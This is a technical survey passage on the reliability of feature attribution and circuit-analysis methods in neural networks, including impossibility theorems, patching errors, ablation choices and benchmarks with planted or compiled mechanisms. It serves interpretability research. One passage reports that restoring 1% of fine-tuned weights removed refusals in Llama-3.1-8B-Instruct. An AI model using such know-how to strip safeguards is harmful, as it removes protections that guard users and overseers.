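Shapley values can be uninformative even when the features are independent and the two definitions of absence agree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. The features all get the same attribution, f(x)/d, even when their values differ. At (10, 1, 0.1), for example, each of the three features gets 1/3.

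### Correcting the uniqueness claims for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues based their argument for the uniqueness of integrated gradients on two claims, neither of which is correct as stated. The first is that path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that integrated gradients, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

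They took the first claim from economic work on sharing the cost of a project. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that costs in that setting never fall as demand grows, and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can rise or fall as an input increases, so the theorem does not carry over. Without those restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For x₁x₂, take a path that starts at (0, 0), goes round the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0) and then runs straight to (1, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −0.5 and x₂ a score of 1.5. The total is correct, but x₁ gets a negative score even though increasing it never lowers the output.

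Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires every score to be zero or positive if no step from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. These include integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a baseline.

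The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only to features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) showed that a method can satisfy the axiom by following a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the requirement that scores stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They prove that, among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both requirements. They also use other sets of axioms to prove uniqueness among a much wider class of methods.

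The choice of axioms can greatly change the attributions. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, while integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients result more equitable, but they doubt that any single method is best for every purpose.

### Completeness and local dependence

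Many people also expect an attribution to describe how the model responds near the input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) defines a minimal version of this, called weak dependence. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it applies a single linear function within each region of its input space. Weak dependence requires the attribution to be constant within each region. The plain gradient satisfies this.

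Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one score per input feature can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for all piecewise-linear models. A linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, so D scores cannot capture all of it. In their example, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives:

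| Input | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The model is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points, yet the ranking reverses. The scores correctly describe the whole path from the baseline, part of which runs through the region where x₂ matters more, and are misleading only if read as describing the model at the input.

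Srinivas and Fleuret address this by scoring the network's bias terms as well as its inputs. In a ReLU network, the output is exactly the sum of all inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets a score of 0 and the outer constant gets 1. This method satisfies both requirements, but a deep network has a bias for almost every neuron, so the full explanation is much longer than a heatmap.

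### When attributions do no better than guessing

People often use attributions to answer local questions. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a preprint that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, prove that many popular methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. The theorem has four premises:

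- The question is how the output behaves as one feature moves within a small distance of its current value.
- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP qualify.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the small neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does.
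- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models with each local behaviour the user wants to tell apart, combined with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution score to decide whether a model rises or falls near the input. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right on any rising model, and q its lowest probability of being right on any falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q is at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

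A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 0.8, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = +1, but the slope at the input is −5. The model f(x) = x also gets +1, and its slope is 1, so you can't tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise the output. If the first model's output instead starts at 3 and falls to 2 at x = 0.8, its behaviour near the input is unchanged, but the score becomes −2.

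The proof constructs such a model for every combination of score and local behaviour. When there are many features, it uses models that depend on only one of them. Linearity then reduces the problem to a single feature, and completeness fixes the score. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example with the rare point (5, 5), y gets a score of 22.5 if the model is y² and y is the only feature, but 13.25 if the model is y² + x.

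Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is always enough to determine whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, while complete and linear methods still fail at this because they also depend on the distant baseline.

A worst-case theorem would matter less if the troublesome models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1. This condition is not quite sufficient. For example, when n = 2, the signs differ about 31% of the time if half the baselines are −0.8 and half are 0.8, but only about 2% of the time if all of them are 0.8, although the average of x² is 0.64 in both cases. The score is a better guide to local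 behaviour when the baseline is close to the input. The bound does hold if the baselines also average zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, computed attributions for 20 examples, and compared them with how the output changed when they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests varied one pixel at a time, whereas people normally use heatmaps to find important regions.

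### Rankings of correlated features

Attributions can also change when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, which means strongly correlated. They define the three terms as follows:

- A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution scores do.
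- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- A complete ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to whether scores add up to the output.

The impossibility result assumes that training can produce one model that scores feature j above feature k and another that scores k above j. This is plausible for collinear features, because a model can rely on either one and perform about equally well. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the second model, which makes it unfaithful to that model's scores.

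Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The full development has 305 theorems, and the core result needs only the assumption about opposite orders. Their estimates of how unequal the scores become rest on further axioms about how models train. Lean verifies that the estimates follow from these axioms, but it can't check whether the axioms describe real training accurately. For boosted decision trees and a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that one feature gets about 5.3 times the score of the other. In their experiments, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth.

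Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy, DASH, trains models from different random seeds and averages the absolute SHAP values. It gives up completeness by reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. With a finite number of models, the averages for two interchangeable features will still differ slightly, so the analyst needs a statistical test to decide when to declare a tie.

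An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If a bank's deployed model relies on income and ignores a correlated debt ratio, reporting the two features as tied would be wrong for that model. Someone investigating a single deployed model can give up stability instead, since they only need to explain that model.

### Asking the model directly

These theorems leave room for useful attributions because each one concerns a particular kind of question and class of models. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the two are compatible, contrary to how Caraker and colleagues describe the result of Bilodeau and colleagues. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its local behaviour. A complete method also validly accounts for the change in output between the baseline and the input, if that is what the user wants to know.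 However, knowing only that the model's slope is bounded is not enough for these methods to answer questions about local behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output is zero at the input, and the user wants to know whether it reaches ε anywhere as a feature moves through an interval of width δ. If the slope never exceeds L, the output cannot rise to ε and return to zero in less than a distance of 2ε/L. A random query therefore has a chance of 2ε/(Lδ) of catching it, and n queries catch it with probability

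1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a feature range of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so at least one of five queries succeeds about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90%. The number also grows with the maximum slope L, which is usually unknown for a large network. If L were 100, a single feature would need about 575 queries for a 90% success rate.

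### Inferences that an axiom supports

An axiom describes how a method behaves across all models, so it supports only limited conclusions about a single attribution. If a method satisfies the dummy axiom and gives a feature a non-zero score, the model's output must depend on that feature for at least some inputs, apart from numerical error. This could help auditors check a model that is supposed to ignore a feature. The non-zero score does not show that the feature matters near the input being explained, or in which direction it affects the output.

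The reverse inference, that a feature with a score near zero has no effect, is invalid. If the function that peaks at x = 0.8 started at 1 instead of 0, its score would be zero, even though its slope at the input would still be −5. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. No axiom in the table justifies that inference. A safety investigator who finds a near-zero score for a suspicious phrase in a prompt should therefore change the phrase and run the model again before ruling it out.

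## Testing attributions by changing the model's components

Researchers can test a claim about the input by altering the input and running the model again. A claim about the model's internal parts needs a similar test, in which they ablate or patch those parts and measure how the output changes.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A circuit is necessary for a task if the model does worse without it. It is sufficient if it performs the task about as well as the full model when researchers ablate everything else. It is specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than on unrelated ones.

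Suppose a model answers 90% of addition questions correctly, and removing a circuit reduces this to 20%. If removing a random set of components of the same size reduces it to 25%, the drop is weak evidence that the circuit in particular is necessary for addition. If removing the circuit also ruins the model's geography answers, the circuit may contain something that every task depends on. Claims that certain components produce deception have the same problem, because removing components needed for all language use would also stop the deception.

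For sufficiency, researchers often patch every component outside the circuit with its activation from a contrasting prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the usual score, often called the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (circuit − contrast) / (full − contrast)

Here "full" is the full model's result on the original prompt, "contrast" is its result on the contrasting prompt, and "circuit" is the result with only the circuit intact. The result is usually the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers. If full is 4, contrast is −2 and circuit is 2.5, then F = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

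### Redundant components

If a component has a backup, it can be sufficient without being necessary. Take the function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), where removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because it also counts what an input adds when the other is absent.

Only removing both inputs together reveals the dependence. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ interventions. Even testing every pair takes a lot of compute. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention), which form 27,261 pairs. A model with 350,000 neurons has about 61 billion neuron pairs.

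Patching random groups of components finds some of these cases with less compute. Kramár and colleagues put each component into the group with probability p, then compare the average effect of groups that include it with the average effect of groups that don't. In the max example, a group containing x₁ changes the output only if it also contains x₂, which happens with probability p. Groups without x₁ never change it. The estimated effect of x₁ is therefore p in size instead of zero, which is small if p is small but detectable with enough groups. They also use these averages to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component they have not patched individually. The bound assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, so it is least reliable when components are redundant.

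### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching uses (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a to estimate how much an output measure M would change if a component's activation on one prompt, a, were replaced with its activation on another, a′. The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly between a and a′.

The error can be large when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two earlier words, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for some score s. If s is 6 on the original prompt and −1 on the other, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a change of −0.73. The slope at s = 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −7 × 0.0025, or about −0.017, which is roughly 40 times too small. AtP*, an improved version that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.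 Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect, through one later layer, of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. AtP* repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1, so the component no longer looks negligible. This takes one backward pass per layer. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts.

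Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with real patches for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. On indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, one attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

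Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers after the component. The curvature of the output, measured through the whole network, was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on local curvature produced errors above 750%. Their main comparison did not include AtP*, so these figures do not measure how much error would remain with that method.

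### Repairs

Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to the estimate, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. A high ratio of this term to the original estimate suggests that the original estimate may be unreliable. The ratio was 1.32 for the misranked head, well above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two thirds of its flags were false alarms. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. It reduced the error for GPT-2 on IOI from 18% to 12%, but raised it for Pythia-410M from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 3% for GPT-2 and 18% for Pythia-410M.

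Integrated gradients can also deal with saturation. In the attention example, averaging the slope from s = 6 to s = −1 gives the correct change of −0.73. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) does this for all components at once by moving the whole input from one prompt to the other. This makes it fast, but its scores don't estimate the effect of patching each component separately. Take the product x₁x₂, where both factors are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Patching either factor alone changes the output by −1, as the plain gradient predicts. Integrated gradients gives each factor −0.5 because it splits the joint change between them.

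Moving one component at a time avoids this problem, and with enough steps the result should equal the real patch. But it needs separate passes for every component, which takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, ten steps reduced the error to about 3% for GPT-2 on IOI, but left an error of 41% for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. For Pythia-410M on IOI, the error was about 17% with ten steps and 18% with 35, so the remaining error there can't be explained by too few steps.

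Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It holds attention weights and normalization denominators constant, and treats activation functions in a similar way. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Researchers also have to choose propagation rules to suit each architecture. Estimates can be wrong even when the correlation is high, since estimates that were all half the true size would have a correlation of 1.

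Matryoshka attribution learns the scores instead. At each training step, it picks a random number k and turns the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each component's weight sets the mix of its activation in the current run and its activation from the contrasting prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the scores produce a single ranking that gives a circuit of any size.

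Arora and colleagues report a score of 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve of F as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the model to all of it. If every circuit matched the full model, F would be 1 throughout and the area would be about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if they omit components that favour the wrong one. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that F has no upper limit and add a measure based on how often the original answer wins. The leaderboard result is good evidence that the method finds components that can drive an answer, but weaker evidence that its circuits behave like the model.

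A separate experiment on refusals is closer to what a safety investigator needs. Arora and colleagues used the method to rank the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed refusals, while the model kept its other capabilities. The experiment tests both whether refusals depend on those changes and whether the changes are specific to refusals.

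### Comparing estimates with real patches

The basic check on any of these methods is to patch some components and compare the measured effects with the estimates. Patching only the components with the highest estimates is not enough, because the errors in those estimates are weak evidence about the errors in the others.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, demonstrate this with 256 real patches per layer. When they corrected all the other neurons by the median error of the highest-scoring ones, the average error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for IOI on Gemma-2-9B. They then sorted the neurons by estimated effect, divided them into eight equal groups and sampled equally from each. Correcting by the median error of this sample, and using the remaining patches to check the highest estimates, lowered the average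 error by 17% to 26% compared with checking only the highest estimates. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons were large enough, and 128 brought no consistent improvement.

A sample of this size shows the typical error but will probably miss rare large ones. If attribution patching is badly wrong for 10 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, a random sample of 64 has only about a 4% chance of including any of them. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Patching random groups is a better way to find these errors.

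Corrections learned on earlier prompts take less compute but can make estimates less accurate. They lowered the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion but raised it by 52% for IOI on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they prioritized components with large estimates when measuring the errors used to learn the corrections.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific

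Even if a method accurately estimates each component's effect, its highest-scoring components may not form a circuit specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science exam.

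For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. As a control, they did the same to a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same number of each type. Necessity is how much more accuracy fell than in this control, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated the tests with individual neurons in place of whole heads and MLP blocks.

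| Units and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples, and most passed the necessity test. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but covered only a small part of what mattered on any one example. High reuse also did not guarantee necessity, since the Boolean logic circuits recurred across examples but removing them did little more damage than removing the control set.

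The gap can be small even when two circuits differ, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. If removing either circuit wipes out a model's performance, the gap is zero. The circuits in this study did overlap, however. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For every task except addition, this harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

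The model may use the shared components for everything. In that case the attribution is correct, but calling the result "the addition circuit" is misleading. The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, which is less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

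In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit outperforms the full model on about half of the prompts, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
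- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

The three tests were applied to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit that completes a range of years with an end year later than the start, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and half of those in the year circuit, could be removed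 with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

The strict tests can reject a good circuit or pass a poor one. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data do not show a violation, so a test with too few prompts could pass a poor circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

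The more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are not arbitrary, even though they fail the strict tests. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

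Shi and colleagues conclude, however, that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Removing the IOI or year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced activations with values from a contrasting prompt, but not when they set activations to zero.

### The choice of ablation

The effect of ablating a component depends on what replaces its value. For example, a component might add 5 to the model's output on every prompt. Setting its value to zero lowers the output by 5, but replacing it with its average, or with its value from another prompt, changes nothing. Zero ablation shows that the component contributes to the output, while the other two ablations show that its contribution doesn't vary between prompts.

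Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, from whole MLP blocks to sparse features
- whether to ablate components, connections or longer paths
- the replacement value: zero, an average, noise or a value from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token position or only some
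- whether to damage a normal run or restore a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

The options they list allow 384 combinations, although some may not be useful. No two of the published studies they compared made all the same choices. Seth and colleagues report that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so their software shows results for several kinds of ablation side by side. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the ablation, and scores from different papers are often not comparable.

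A more basic objection is that an ablated model may be in a state that never occurs in normal use. If later layers have never received a zero from some component, the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Occlusion tests on images face the same objection. Kramár and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using only activations from real prompts, but the combination of activations can still be unnatural, as when one layer carries information about the Louvre and all the others carry information about the Colosseum.

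Random controls also partly address this problem, because they disturb the model in a similar way. If removing a circuit does much more harm than removing a matched random set, the strangeness of the disturbance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Repeating the test with a different replacement value also helps. Li and Subramani repeated their test with averages instead of zeros, and their conclusions held.

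### Patching a single direction

Sometimes the claim is about one direction in a component's activations, such as one that represents whether a statement is true. Researchers can test the claim by patching the activation only along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect even though the model does not normally use the direction.

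A small network shows how patching along a direction can mislead. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third unit, since the first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero. The activations are (1, 0, 1) on a prompt with x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) on a prompt with x = 5. If we patch the second prompt's value into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0), the patch spreads the difference of 4 in the first unit equally over the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had changed x itself.

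The patch takes information from a unit that doesn't affect the output and uses it to activate a unit that is normally inactive. A search for the direction with the strongest effect can easily find such a combination. Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in the IOI task.

This illusion may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model, because the direction does control the output. But it is a serious error when investigating why a model behaved as it did. Patching the two parts of the direction separately exposes the illusion here, since neither has any effect alone. Another check is to compare the patched activations with those on ordinary prompts. In this network, the patch would set the second unit to 2, a value that no prompt produces.

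## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Intervening on a network shows whether a component affects the output, but it can't confirm that an attribution has found the right mechanism, because nobody knows the mechanism of an ordinary network. Researchers therefore also test methods on networks whose mechanism they know. These tests are positive controls, the counterpart of null models, and check whether a method finds something that is there. One example is the synthetic SAE test, in which three of four SAE types missed nearly all the true features.

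A positive control also makes negative results more credible. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models to test whether language models copy rare and common tokens with different circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different.

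Their tests might have been too weak to detect a difference. To check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, each signaled by a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six trained models, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss small differences. For the main test to have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap, the gap had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

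### How researchers know the mechanism

Researchers can write a network's weights by hand or with a compiler, so they know what every component does. The main doubt is whether such a network resembles a trained one.

Researchers can also train a network while forcing chosen components to perform chosen functions. Gradient descent sets the weights, so the result is more realistic. But the claim that the network uses the intended mechanism then rests on experiments, which cover only certain inputs and interventions.

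Researchers can also plant a behaviour in an otherwise ordinary network by changing its training data. If the behaviour shows up in tests, they know what the model does, and sometimes which cue in the input triggers it, but not which components are responsible. They can therefore use the planted behaviour to test a heatmap over the input or an investigator's conclusion about the model's behaviour, but not a circuit.

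### Planted cues in images

Suppose researchers shuffle the labels of a photo collection so that no classifier could exceed 60% accuracy, then add small marks that reveal the new labels. If a network reaches 95% on new marked photos, removing the marks would lower its accuracy to at most 60%, so its answer must change on at least 35% of the photos. A correct heatmap should highlight the marks on those photos.

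In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that the correct attribution was known. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (the parts of the input that a model selects as the basis for its prediction). They recommended testing new attribution methods against a known answer before deployment.

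It is sometimes enough to know which features should score higher, without knowing their exact scores. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. For example, an object should score higher in a model trained to identify it than in a model trained to identify the scene around it. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to give high scores to less important features.

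CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, tests networks on questions about computer-generated scenes. The objects each question is about are known, so researchers can check whether the heatmap falls on them. These objects show where the relevant evidence is, but not whether the network used it. A network might answer correctly from a shortcut elsewhere in the picture, and a faithful heatmap would then score worse for showing it. The first example avoids this problem by shuffling the labels, so that a network can reach such high accuracy only by using the marks.

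In all these tests, the researchers know what to look for. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that attributions could show that a classifier relied on a planted background. But people who tried to spot defective models with the attributions failed, and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then studied the harder case in which the user does not know what the spurious signal is. They trained models that verifiably relied on a planted signal and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, concept activation (which tests whether a human-chosen concept influences the output) and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the signal, especially when it was hard to see,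 such as a blurred background.

This is plausible because a heatmap highlights locations in an image, and blur has no specific location. If a classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a bright spot on the tag is easy to understand. But a faithful heatmap for a classifier that relies on blur might highlight much of the background, which would give someone little reason to think of blur unless they already suspected it.

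Feature attributions also indicated reliance on the planted signal in models that didn't use it, so an investigator who checks for a known artifact can be misled too. Running the same check on a model trained without the artifact would show how often this happens.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, suggesting in its title that some explanations may be effective. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method detects unknown spurious correlations, designed to be comparable across all types of explanation. A good score would show that the explanations contain information about these correlations, but not that a person could find it, which is the step that failed in the 2020 user study.

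### Compiled transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in a language called RASP. Tracr compiles operations on a single position into MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

One of their programs calculates, for each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answer at the last position is 2/4. The compiler lists the program's steps and works out every value each step can produce. It then translates each step into an MLP block or attention head, arranges these in layers and writes the weights. In the finished model, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and the next attention head averages these marks.

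Each variable in the program has directions in the model's activations that no other variable uses. This model has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the running share. It also contains an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because Tracr's models always alternate the two types. A large attribution score for either of these layers is a false positive, and the same compiled model can also expose false negatives.

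The main weakness of compiled models is their neat arrangement. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features don't share dimensions as features seem to in trained language models. A method could do well on a compiled model just by picking out the components that are active at all. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, which makes them overlap. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that some components are still entirely zero after compression.

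### Transformers trained to match a circuit

Gupta and colleagues train transformers to implement known circuits. They start with interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable of a program to a component of the transformer. The method replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, makes the same swap for the corresponding variable in the program, and trains the transformer to match the program's output.

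This leaves the other components unconstrained. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component computes it correctly. Of two unassigned components, one could add x to the output and the other could add −x. These cancel in every normal run, so the transformer is always right, and it also passes every swap of the assigned component. But patching either unassigned component alone changes the output, so both belong to the mechanism in practice. In the experiments, unassigned components often affected the output of transformers trained this way.

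InterpBench therefore adds a strictness penalty. During training, Gupta and colleagues also patched the unassigned components and penalized any change in the output. They trained the transformers until they passed every test with both kinds of patch on the validation data. They released 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The guarantee depends on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their averages, only those in the circuit had an effect, but when they set components to zero, some outside the circuit did too. Their penalty allows this because a component outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output, which only zero ablation removes. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

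A comparison of methods for finding circuits used 16 of the models. ACDC, which removes the connections whose patching has the least effect, did significantly better than every method except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly. ACDC scored higher than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, in about 74% of pairwise comparisons. Earlier tests on circuits found by humans had not shown this difference.

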